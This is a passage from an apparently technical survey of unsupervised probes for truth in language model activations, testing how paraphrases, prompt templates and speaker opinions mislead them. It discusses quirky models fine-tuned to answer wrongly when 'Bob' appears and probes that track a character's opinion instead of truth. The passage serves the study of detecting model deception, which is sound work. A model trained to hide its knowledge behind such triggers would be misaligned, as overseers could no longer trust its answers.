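Paraphrases can rule out features of a question's wording, but not properties of the question itself, such as its topic. The feature in the fourth row is +1 for one wording with "Yes" and for the other with "No", and −1 otherwise. With one wording per question, it scores as well as truth, but with a cluster of wordings, its score falls to −2. Topic combined with the answer keeps its score of 4, because a question about animals is still about animals after rewording.

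Since truth and the topic combination both score 4, any mixture of the two directions also scores 4, and the method does not favor either. If the topic combination had a variance of 9, it would score 36, and the method would choose it over truth. The random words "Banana" and "Shed" would count as wording if the researcher drew a new word for each paraphrase, and as a property of the question if all its paraphrases had the same word.

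Averaging does part of the work even without an invariance term. Suppose the researcher chooses the wording feature at random for each of the k paraphrases, instead of balancing it. The centroids then have a variance of 1/k along the combined wording direction, and the average variance within clusters is 1 − 1/k. The total score is

2/k + 2/k − 2(1 − 1/k) = 6/k − 2.

That score is 1 for two paraphrases, 0 for three and −1.4 for ten. Without the invariance term, it would be 4/k, which is always positive. A wording feature with a variance of 10 and five paraphrases would score 8, higher than truth. With the invariance term, it scores −8. So the term matters most when wording is much more salient than truth and there are few paraphrases to average.

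Paraphrases that accidentally reverse the right answer reduce the score for truth. Suppose this happens to one of the four paraphrases in 10% of clusters. In those clusters, the centroids move halfway to zero along the truth direction, and the variance within the cluster rises from 0 to 0.75. The variance and negation terms for truth each fall from 2 to 1.85, and the invariance term falls to −0.15, for a total of 3.55. If the reversed paraphrases keep the topic, the topic combination still scores 4, which is now higher than the score for truth.

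### Results on the Quirky Models benchmark

EleutherAI's team tested VINC-S on the 12-task benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Its models were fine-tuned to make systematic errors if the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly if it contained "Alice". The team trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob", where a good probe should still detect the right answer.

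Before fitting the probes, they used a procedure called LEACE to remove linear information about which answer and which paraphrase each activation came from. Like subtracting the means, this leaves behind combinations of features, such as those in the example.

The best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers and tasks. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.63 and CRC 0.611. These figures come from the version of the experiment that put every paraphrase in the same surrounding text.

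The score of 0.648 applies to all settings that included the variance term and left out the negation term, so the division of the remaining weight between paraphrase invariance and supervision can't have mattered much. The team concluded that invariance might be slightly useful and supervision was no better than variance, perhaps marginally worse. At the earliest layer where probes came close to their best score on familiar data, almost any setting that included variance worked.

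Across all layers, the negation term made the probes worse. This is hard to reconcile with the worked example, where dropping that term gives topic the same score as truth. The evaluation method may explain part of the discrepancy. The team scored each question by subtracting the "No" score from the "Yes" score and averaging over the paraphrases. This builds in some consistency regardless of what the probe has learned, and they found that it had a large effect on performance. They scored the baselines the same way, so the extra terms had less to add.

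The team acknowledged that the test also had a weakness. The probes read activations at the answer token, but the models' fine-tuning had not covered the activations at that position in the contrast pairs. A different set-up might give better results, but these results give little reason to expect that. The team judged the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful because they found no evidence that any method generalised predictably better. Laurito and colleagues nevertheless use VINC, an unsupervised version, as the default method in their software package, and describe it as a faster alternative to CCS.

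### Training models to agree across wordings

Researchers at OpenAI had tried a similar idea on whole models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they fine-tuned strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from weaker ones, hoping that the strong models would learn the task without copying the errors. In one variant, the strong model rephrased each input, and an extra loss penalised it for making different predictions on the two versions. This did not improve results on the datasets they tried.

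The paper reports this result in two sentences, without figures, among several preliminary experiments that the researchers had not fully tuned. The result concerns fine-tuning, which changes the model, so it is only indirect evidence about probes. But we would expect it from the worked example. Whether the weak model would answer yes is a property of the question, so a strong model that copies the weak model's answers can be perfectly consistent across wordings.

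EleutherAI's team saw the OpenAI result as some evidence against paraphrase invariance in general. They still thought the idea was worth revisiting with more capable models, which may be more likely to treat paraphrases alike.

Two older studies of model outputs suggest that a model that is consistent in one way isn't necessarily consistent in another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested prompts designed to make GPT-4 more consistent. With a prompt aimed at negation, strong violations remained in 2.9% of the negation tests and 17.3% of the paraphrase tests. With a prompt aimed at paraphrase, the figures were 12.6% and 14.4%.

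*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to reason consistently whether or not the prompt hinted at the user's opinion. The researchers tested it on 600 questions, each in ten wordings that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. They used entropy to measure how much the answers to each question varied, with 0 bits meaning all ten agreed and 1 bit meaning they split evenly between two answers. Average entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after. A researcher who wants a probe to ignore both wording and opinion should therefore test for each separately.

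### Supervised probes on reworded text

Probes trained with labels show how well a truth direction survives rewording, without the added difficulty of finding that direction unsupervised. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the most severe failure. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the "honest" version from those of the "dishonest" one with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

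Zolfaghari then applied the directions learned from the original questions to reworded versions of 106 other questions. The table gives the AUC for three kinds of rewording. For Gemma-2-2B, it shows one of three training runs.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Translated and translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
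| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.551 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

She concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Replacing a few words did as much damage as translating the whole question into another language and back, although we would expect more rewording to do more harm. It would also be strange for the direction to fail when words are replaced with synonyms, since the same kind of probe transferred from the original questions to exam questions on subjects such as physics and philosophy, with an AUC above 0.99 on four of the five models.

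The fine-tuning itself may have caused the failure. Zolfaghari used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model, and she showed that a probe can tell two LoRA versions apart almost perfectly even when their training data differ only at random. She also reports that the versions in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment, because she had lost access to the original computing environment. If so, the direction might have failed even on the original wording. Her probes also distinguish two models from each other, so they provide little evidence about how one model represents true and false statements.

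Mishra and colleagues ran a better-controlled test and found a much smaller effect. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had each pair rewritten in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, abbreviated clinical notes, and internet slang. They trained linear probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC averaged 0.775 on textbook prose and 0.095 lower on the other styles. Clinical notes were the hardest style for every model.

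The paper calls this drop modest, given how unusual some of the rewritten text was. But the probes lost about a third of their advantage over pure guessing, which would score 0.5. A smaller version of the experiment, using Gemini 3 Flash to paraphrase, gave an average drop of 0.079, so the result doesn't depend on one model's style. Removing the 40% of rewritten wrong answers that GPT-5 Nano had rated poorly changed the drop by less than 0.001, so the result doesn't depend on how strictly those answers are judged either.

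Training on a mixture of all four styles made performance more even, recovering 0.061 AUROC on the three unfamiliar styles, but it didn't make the probe better overall. The probe averaged 0.729 across the four styles, compared with 0.725 to 0.755 for probes trained on a single style.

The textbook probes also had a bigger problem than wording. When the team applied them to questions from a different medical exam, the AUROC fell by 0.21. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the style of the training data barely changed the AUROC (0.561 before, 0.559 after). By elimination, the team suspects that the drop came from how the exam's authors wrote the wrong answers. If so, the probes had partly learned a property of the questions and answers that no paraphrase would remove.

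In a gentler test, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added openings such as "To be precise" and "Simply put" to right and wrong answers. A probe on Qwen2-7B had an AUC of 0.998 on its training data and 0.926 on the altered answers to new questions. The paper attributes the difference to features specific to the paraphrases. Most of it is probably the usual gap between training and test data, since the paper's ordinary probes on the same model scored about 0.91 to 0.94 on new questions without any rewording. The openings barely affected the probe, but they left the wording of the answers unchanged.

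These studies train a probe on one wording and test it on another. A failure could mean that the probe learned the wrong direction, or that the model represents truth less clearly in the new wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* separates these explanations by training a new probe on each altered version of the text. On simple true and false statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 before the text was altered. The AUC fell as typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order made the text less like ordinary writing. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUC more than its effect on the text's probability would suggest, though machine translation may also have changed some meanings. Inserting "not" did not lower the AUC of probes trained on the negated sentences.

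If the model represents truth poorly in some wordings, an invariance term that requires a probe to score paraphrases equally can't restore the missing information. It may instead favour features that the model represents clearly in every wording, such as topic. The researchers used artificial changes partly because they found it hard to automate natural paraphrases that keep the meaning but differ enough from the original.

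Simple measures such as length won't predict which paraphrases will lead a model to answer wrongly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrases that did so were slightly longer and had somewhat more complex syntax on average, but length alone did not clearly separate them from harmless ones.

### Agreement across related questions

If rewording can't rule out properties of a question, a natural next step is to compare different questions about the same subject. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with model outputs, starting with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%, which shows that a model can answer a question the same way every time and still change its answer when the context changes.

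The team then wrote roughly eight related questions for each fact, including ones about its prerequisites and implications. To score a model, they multiply its accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related ones. For example, a model that always answers the main question correctly, and answers three related ones correctly 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, would score 1 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.69.

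Among facts that a model always got right without interference, accuracy fell less on those with high scores. When other speakers made misleading statements, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 25.7 points on the 35% with the lowest. For a version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length, accuracy fell by 11.3 and 22.6 points.

The measure can't be used directly in a label-free search, because computing it requires the correct answers to all the questions. Many of the related questions also share only a theme, so the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to another. A probe would need questions that are logically linked.

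## Changing the prompt template

A template is the fixed wording into which a researcher inserts each question and answer. Changing the template keeps the claim word for word and changes the text around it, unlike a paraphrase, which rewords the claim itself. For example, "The city of Paris is in France." and "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:" put the same claim in two templates.

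Changing the template leaves the claim unchanged, so the claim can't lose a hedge or a "not", and nobody has to check thousands of rewritten sentences. But a mistake in a template affects every question that uses it. Burns and colleagues wrote eight templates for sorting news items. Most ask for the topic, but one asks which section of a newspaper the item would probably appear in. For a report on the sale of a football club, these two questions could have different answers, "business" and "sports".

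### Three uses of several templates

Researchers combine templates in three ways, only one of which requires a probe to give the same answer in each.

The simplest way to use several templates is to average the scores that a question receives in them, as EleutherAI did with its paraphrases. Averaging happens after training, so it doesn't affect which feature the probe learns. It reduces errors specific to one template, but it doesn't help if the probe has learned a wrong feature that gives the same answer in every template.

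Researchers can also subtract the means separately for each template, as both Burns's team and Farquhar's did, because the answer words may affect the activations differently in different templates. Suppose "Yes" adds y₁ and "No" adds −y₁ in template A, while they add y₂ and −y₂ in template B. Subtracting one mean for all the "Yes" texts and one for all the "No" texts leaves (y₁ − y₂)/2 on the "Yes" texts in A and the opposite in B, with the signs reversed for "No". A probe could then satisfy the CCS loss by answering "Yes" to every question in A and "No" to every question in B. Using separate means for each template removes this feature. This is centring within clusters the researcher knows in advance, so each template must include some questions whose right answer is "Yes" and some whose right answer is "No".

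To make a probe invariant to the template, the researcher has to penalise it for scoring the same claim and answer differently in two templates, for instance with the penalty [p_A(x) − p_B(x)]². Suppose a probe scores the "Yes" and "No" halves of a pair 0.95 and 0.05 in template A, but 0.05 and 0.95 in template B. The CCS loss is only 0.0025 in each template, although the probe gives opposite answers in the two. Averaging each half's scores across the templates gives an uninformative 0.5. The invariance penalty is 0.81 for each half.

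Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all the templates together. This discourages the probe from using features that exist in only one template, because the same weights have to work in all of them. But their loss never compares answers across templates, so it does not require the probe to give the same answer when a question's template changes.

In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on unlabelled examples so that its outputs for a task agreed across prompts. The fine-tuned model beat T0 on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 percentage points. We would expect such a gain if a model's correct answers vary less between prompts than its mistakes do. The evidence for probes is less encouraging. EleutherAI tried its invariance term both with the same frame around every paraphrase and with randomly varied templates, and found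 only small effects.

### How much accuracy varies between templates

Burns and colleagues measured how sensitive each method was to the template. For each model and dataset, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, then averaged over the datasets. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
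| RoBERTa | 5.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| DeBERTa | 8.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| T5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 9.6 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| T0 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Mean without T0 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

CCS roughly halved the spread, but the comparison is biased in its favor because the CCS probes had trained on all of these templates, whereas zero-shot prompting involves no training. The 3.2-point spread therefore covers only templates the probes had seen in training. A low spread can also result from low accuracy, since a probe that guesses does equally badly on every template. GPT-J has both the smallest CCS spread and the lowest CCS accuracy. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee the same answers, since a probe that is right 70% of the time on each of two templates could still answer 60% of the questions differently.

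Two smaller experiments give better evidence that a CCS probe can work when the template changes. In one, the team trained on a few pairs from a single template and tested on all of them. They chose the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which takes labels to identify. The probes often did well, sometimes after training on just one pair, although results varied greatly between datasets. In the other experiment, the team moved the answer from the end of the prompt to the middle, so that each prompt stated that a review was positive or negative before quoting it. CCS scored 93.7% on Amazon reviews with DeBERTa, against about 94% for a fine-tuned version of the model with the usual templates. However, sentiment is an easy task, and these models represent it clearly.

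Farquhar and colleagues compared training on several templates with training on one and found no systematic gain. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ's reading questions for Chinchilla and T5, but slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla and on topic classification for T5. Most other results were about the same, so they used one template in their main experiments. This comparison doesn't test invariance, because the loss again contained no penalty for disagreement between templates.

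### Professor Smith and the literal reading

Farquhar's team also tested whether the template affects what a label-free method finds. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with a true or a false answer. With the default template, they asked whether the answer was true or false, and the two prompts in each contrast pair ended in "True" and "False".

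The "literal" template put an instruction in front of this, telling the model to read each question literally and as about the real world, research the answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" if in any doubt. The "professor" template gave the same instruction but attributed both it and the answers that followed to a Professor Smith. TruthfulQA had found that this text made a model's own answers more accurate.

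On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default template and higher with the other two, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. The literal template helped without mentioning a professor, so the improvement doesn't depend on a character. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and on the original T5 most methods were close to chance with every template.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B. The researchers thought TruthfulQA contained too many ambiguous questions, and their results on it were too noisy to support a conclusion. They relied instead on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims, many designed to trick a model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with ordinary centring for the label-free probes.

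| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| CRC-TPC | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| The model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

Centring within clusters changed no probe score by more than a point. *Cluster-norm* suggests that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge feature. A simpler explanation may be that truth was equally readable in all three templates but stood out more in two of them, since supervised probes scored 81% throughout. With the instruction, the top principal component did almost as well as a probe trained on labels.

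The accuracy of a model's own answers doesn't show which template is best for CCS. Mistral answered least accurately with the professor template, but CCS did best with it. Mistral, Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 each answered most accurately with a different one of the three templates.

### Should a truth detector care about instructions?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if these methods detected truth, an instruction to interpret questions literally shouldn't matter. They add that nobody has a principled way to choose the template, so the probe lacks a principled foundation even if its loss is well motivated.

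An instruction can change whether a statement should count as true, so the claim that instructions shouldn't matter is too strong. "Vampires can't enter a house without an invitation" is true as a statement about folklore but not as a claim about the real world. A perfect truth probe should change its score when the instruction changes from one reading to the other.

An instruction can also change what the model computes without changing the question. Burns and colleagues say that CCS requires a model that can judge whether a text is true and does so while reading it. A model that is only continuing a text may not need to judge every sentence. If a template prompts it to make that judgement, a truth probe will work better with that template, even though the facts are the same.

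A frame can affect some parts of a model more than others. Burns's team put a string of absurd answers in front of its questions. This prefix did not harm CCS on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but it lowered the accuracy of CCS on the decoder, which produces the output, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Sensitivity to the template therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found something other than truth. But a researcher without labels could not have known that the default template lowered CRC-TPC's score on Mistral by 13 points.

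### Asking the model for a judgement

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, published in April 2026, examines what happens to truth directions when a prompt asks for a judgement. The researchers tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. The six factual tasks include single statements about cities, negations, conjunctions, and counts, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. The three arithmetic tasks use equations with one, two or three operations.

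For each task and layer, the researchers trained a supervised linear probe on the last token's activation in each of two templates. One template contained only the statement, and the other added "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

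The cosines were mostly low in early and middle layers. For single statements, negations and conjunctions, the directions were almost at right angles. For counting and arithmetic, they became more similar in the last layers. Probes from differently worded instructions, such as a request to say whether a statement is "TRUE or FALSE", were closely aligned with each other.

A low cosine is weak evidence that two probes detect different things, since Roger found 20 orthogonal directions that were all accurate on UnifiedQA. The researchers therefore also applied the probes trained without an instruction to activations from the template that included one. Arithmetic probes lost only some accuracy. Probes for single and negated statements got sharply worse in certain layers, and the counting probes did much worse throughout. A constant shift in the activations can't explain these losses, because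 adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Asking for a judgement also made some probes more general. At layer 25, probes trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without an instruction and 1.0 with one. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. On the Gemma models, the gain was clearest for probes trained on counting. In some cases, however, truth became readable only at a later layer with an instruction, or the best score on the task itself fell.

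The paper attributes the change in direction to the instruction, but its control experiments suggest that the word "Answer" at the end causes much of it. When the researchers kept "Is the following correct?" and removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those without an instruction. Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference. Two other prompts ended in "Answer:" without requesting a judgement, one of which began with the meaningless "Green table running bright". Both turned the directions away from the originals in most layers, though less than real instructions did. But neither improved transfer between tasks, so that benefit seems to depend on asking for a judgement.

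One possible explanation is that the model is about to give a verdict after "Answer:", so its last activation contains information about that verdict. At the end of a bare statement, the model only has to predict how the text continues.

### When the direction of truth changes

A probe may be able to give equal scores in two templates even if the direction of truth differs between them. Suppose truth moves the activation by a in template A and by b in template B, where a and b have equal length. A probe along a + b then gives true claims the same positive score in both templates, unless a and b are exactly opposite.

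| Truth in the two templates | Can one linear probe detect it and score both templates equally? |
|---|---|
| Same direction | Yes |
| Directions at right angles | Yes, along a + b |
| Opposite directions | No |
| Readable in only one template | No |

A change of direction does make truth harder to find without labels. Suppose the truth vectors in the two templates, a and b, are at right angles and have a length of 3, while a rival feature has a length of 2.5 and the same direction in both templates. Within either template, the differences between the halves of each pair have a variance of 36 along the truth direction and 25 along the rival, so CRC-TPC finds truth. If we pool equal numbers of pairs from both templates, the variance falls to 18 along every direction in the plane of a and b, because truth varies along a in half the pairs and along b in the other half. The variance along the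 rival is still 25, so CRC-TPC finds the rival instead.

An invariance penalty solves only part of this problem. It favours a + b over a − b, which would make the probe reverse its answers between templates. But it doesn't penalise the rival, which already gives equal scores under both templates. Adding a template can therefore make a label-free search worse, even if truth is the most prominent feature in each template alone.

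The April 2026 study compared probes trained on one template at a time, so it doesn't show how often a shared direction exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers some hope. It found a shared direction even though a probe trained on lies in a setting that reverses the usual expectation of honesty had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth. But finding that direction required labels, which a consistency-based search would not have.

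### Which templates should agree

It is safe to require a probe to be consistent across two templates if every question has the same right answer in both and the model represents truth in a form the probe can read in both.

| Change | Require equal scores? |
|---|---|
| Different line breaks, or "Q:" for "Question:" | Yes |
| "Is this correct?" to "Is this true or false?" | Yes, once the answer words correspond |
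| Swapping the order of two options | Yes, but "choice 1" in one must match "choice 2" in the other |
| Adding a request for a judgement | Only if truth is readable with and without it |
| Adding "interpret this literally" | Only for claims with one plausible reading |
| Asking for the newspaper section instead of the topic | No |

Even a template that keeps the right answer can be a poor choice if it makes the text strange. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, odd wording harmed probe performance even on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. If an odd template has the same effect, requiring a probe to be consistent under it could favour a rival feature, as it could with odd paraphrases.

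The safest set therefore consists of several ordinary requests for a judgement, with the same answer words in the same place. The directions for such templates were closely aligned in the April 2026 study, so requiring agreement across them should do little harm. It would also rule out less than a more varied set would, because the probe could still use features that depend on the request for a judgement. If truth is readable in two templates but no single direction works in both, the researcher should drop the invariance and fit a separate probe for each.

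## Changing the speaker

A prompt can convey someone's views by stating an opinion, naming a character who answers, or beginning with a series of wrong answers. Farquhar et al. consider the beliefs of people whom a model can imitate the hardest alternatives to truth to rule out, because a coherent set of beliefs can satisfy logical tests as well as truth does. Changing the speaker is a natural way to target these alternatives. If a probe has to give the same score when the speaker's opinion changes but the facts don't, it can't simply track the speaker's opinion.

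### Four kinds of change

The table applies four changes to the claim "The Earth orbits the Sun". Bob believes that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Change | Example | Does the claim keep its truth value? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an opinion | "Bob thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. The Earth orbits the Sun." | Yes |
| Naming a character who answers | "Bob: The Earth orbits the Sun." | Yes, unless the claim depends on who is speaking or belongs to a story |
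| Putting wrong answers first | "Is snow black? Yes. Does the Earth orbit the Sun? Yes." | Yes |
| Turning the claim into a report | "Bob thinks that the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |

The report "Bob thinks that the soup is hot" is a claim about Bob, and it is true if he holds that view, whether or not the soup is hot. Requiring equal scores for this report and "The soup is hot" would therefore penalise a perfect truth probe whenever Bob is wrong. Reports also make poor contrast pairs. "Bob thinks that the soup is hot" and "Bob thinks that the soup is not hot" are contraries, and both are false if Bob has no opinion about the soup.

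Adding an opinion to a prompt doesn't change whether a claim is true, but it can change how probable the claim should seem. If the prompt describes Alice as an expert, her opinion is evidence, and it is a reason to shift the model's probabilities towards her view when the answer is uncertain. An opinion is irrelevant only if the model's existing information already settles the answer or there is no reason to trust the person.

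Prompts often make it unclear whether a statement is a claim or a report of what the speaker thinks. A text that ends in "I think it is positive" is literally about the speaker's opinion, which complicates some of the best-known experiments.

### Wrong answers in the context

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when the context encourages a model to answer wrongly. They began every prompt with the same seven questions and absurd answers. According to this prefix, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The team hoped that models would imitate these answers and get the next question wrong, even if they internally represented the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the prefix.

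| Model | Zero-shot, without | Zero-shot, with | CCS, without | CCS, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

UnifiedQA was the only model whose own answers became much worse. On the other five models, the prefix changed zero-shot accuracy by about 3 points at most, and two of them improved.

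The cause of this drop is unclear, because correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect. To investigate, Burns and his co-authors looked at the 100 tokens to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability after film reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first. With it, most of the top tokens were unrelated to sentiment, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. The team took this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context.

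But a model that answers a question about sentiment with a number has lost track of the task, which is different from knowing the answer and asserting the opposite. Two of the questions in the prefix, including one that asks for the square root of a banana, have no right answer. The result shows that CCS can work when a model's output is confused, but it is weak evidence about a character who consistently asserts falsehoods. The test was also easy because every question had the same prefix, which gave a probe no competing way to sort the questions.

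### Alice the expert

An opinion that varies from question to question does give the probe such a way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the same film reviews and model, Chinchilla, that they had used for "Banana" and "Shed". The new prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of reviews and said that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. After each review, the prompt gave Alice's opinion, positive or negative, which the researchers chose at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

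CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. With the random words, whether CCS found the distraction had depended on its starting weights. With Alice's opinion, the results on Chinchilla did not vary in this way. The problem also appeared in every layer the team tried.

A single statement of Alice's opinion was enough on Chinchilla and the original T5. T5-FLAN-XXL, the instruction-tuned version, needed more repetitions, so the team used five in its main test. Even then, the CCS results on this model varied more across starting weights. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where a character's agreement with a solution lowered the accuracy of most label-free methods.

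Farquhar and his co-authors point out that the probe could be detecting whether the two sentiment words in the text are the same, rather than tracking Alice's opinion.

| Alice's opinion | Answer | Agrees with Alice | Words match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | yes | yes |
| Positive | Negative | no | no |
| Negative | Positive | no | no |
| Negative | Negative | yes | yes |

The last two columns are identical, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice would happily watch it again" would separate them, because it leaves no matching word to detect.

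If everyone copies Alice, as the prompt says, then presumably the speaker does too, and "I think it is positive" is true whenever Alice thinks the review is positive. On this literal reading, a probe that tracks Alice's opinion judges that sentence correctly. The experiment clearly shows that a probe can track an opinion instead of the review's sentiment, but it is weaker evidence that the probe misjudged whether the text was true.

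### Alice the anti-capitalist

In another experiment, Farquhar's team described Alice's attitude without stating her opinion on the example in question. They used texts from DBpedia, each with two possible topics to choose from. Half of the texts were about companies, and the rest were about 13 other topics, such as albums and animals.

Each prompt began with three worked examples. In the default version, Alice answered all three correctly. In the modified version, she identified an album correctly but gave the wrong answer for two companies. The modified prompt included the explanation that she avoids saying "Company" because she dislikes capitalism. A fourth example followed, ending in 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'.

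A probe that follows this Alice is wrong about companies and right about all other topics, so its overall accuracy is 50% whichever end of its scale is taken to mean "true". The team therefore used only the non-company texts to decide which end meant "true", and reported accuracy on companies separately.

On Chinchilla, the CCS results depended on the probe's starting weights. Almost half of the 50 probes gave Alice's answers for companies, while the others mostly identified the companies correctly. CCS did fairly well on the remaining topics, so the errors weren't an ordinary failure to learn the task. CRC-TPC and k-means usually found the right topic, even for companies. However, the activations formed four clusters, divided both by answer and by whether the topic was a company, and the team concluded that these methods were still sensitive to the change of prompt.

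The other models showed no such effect. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with both versions of the prompt. On the original T5, CCS was only about 60% accurate on the other topics with either version, apparently because it had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

Matching words can't explain the results on Chinchilla, since Alice had not yet given an opinion on the fourth example. But the final line reports what Alice says. The prompt states that she won't say "Company", so when the example is about a company, the literally true final line is the one in which she gives the wrong topic. The probes that followed Alice arguably found whether the text was true, and the others found the topic of the example. A researcher who wants the topic should end the prompt with "The topic is choice 1", so that the target is a claim about the example and not about Alice.

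### What varying the speaker rules out

Randomising the opinions is enough when a probe learns from labels, because a random opinion predicts the labels no better than guessing. Probes trained without labels can still find random opinions, as they did with Alice's opinions about the film reviews. To stop a probe from tracking her opinion, the researcher has to show the model the same claim with different opinions and penalise the probe for changing its score.

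The algebra used for "Banana" and "Shed" shows why this works. The difference between the centred halves of a contrast pair is again 2cτ + 2ds, where τ is the review's sentiment and c the truth direction. Here s is +1 if Alice calls the review positive and −1 if she calls it negative, and d is the direction for agreement with Alice. If each review appears once with each opinion, averaging its two differences gives

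½[(2cτ + 2d) + (2cτ − 2d)] = 2cτ.

If c and d are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 3, the variance along d falls from 36 to 0, while the variance along c stays at 4. CRC-TPC would then find the sentiment of the review. An invariance penalty like the one for templates has a similar effect on CCS, because it penalises a probe whose score for "It is positive" changes with Alice's opinion.

This removes the speaker's opinion, but not a viewpoint that stays the same throughout. Suppose Alice knows that ostriches don't bury their heads in the sand, while Bob and most other people believe they do. The table shows the values of several features for the claim "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand".

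| Feature | Alice speaking | Bob speaking | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | no | no | yes |
| The current speaker would agree | no | yes | no |
| Bob would agree | yes | yes | yes |
| Most people would agree | yes | yes | yes |

"Bob would agree" survives a change of speaker only if the model represents Bob's view even while Alice is speaking. Popular belief is more likely to survive, since a model may use it in any context. It depends on the question rather than the speaker, so changing the speaker can't remove it, just as rewording a question can't remove its topic.

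The penalty also depends on the choice of speakers. If a probe confidently follows the current speaker, its average penalty equals the share of claims on which the speakers disagree. If Alice and Bob disagree on only 2% of claims, the penalty is 0.02. A mistake that all the speakers share adds nothing to the penalty.

### Can the viewpoints be listed?

Whether the surviving viewpoints matter depends on how many there are. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) worried that there could be many truth-like features, which give a statement a probability of p and its negation 1 − p. According to Farquhar's team, he worried about this because language models can play many roles. Burns replied by email that in practice CCS seemed to work and did not seem to find stranger features of this kind. That satisfied Huben, but Farquhar's experiments later showed that CCS can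 find someone's opinion when the prompt makes it conspicuous.

Burns gave a fuller argument in his 2022 essay, where he expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. Considering what is true and what a person would say might help the model on a random question, but considering what Bill Gates in particular would say would rarely help unless the prompt asked about him.

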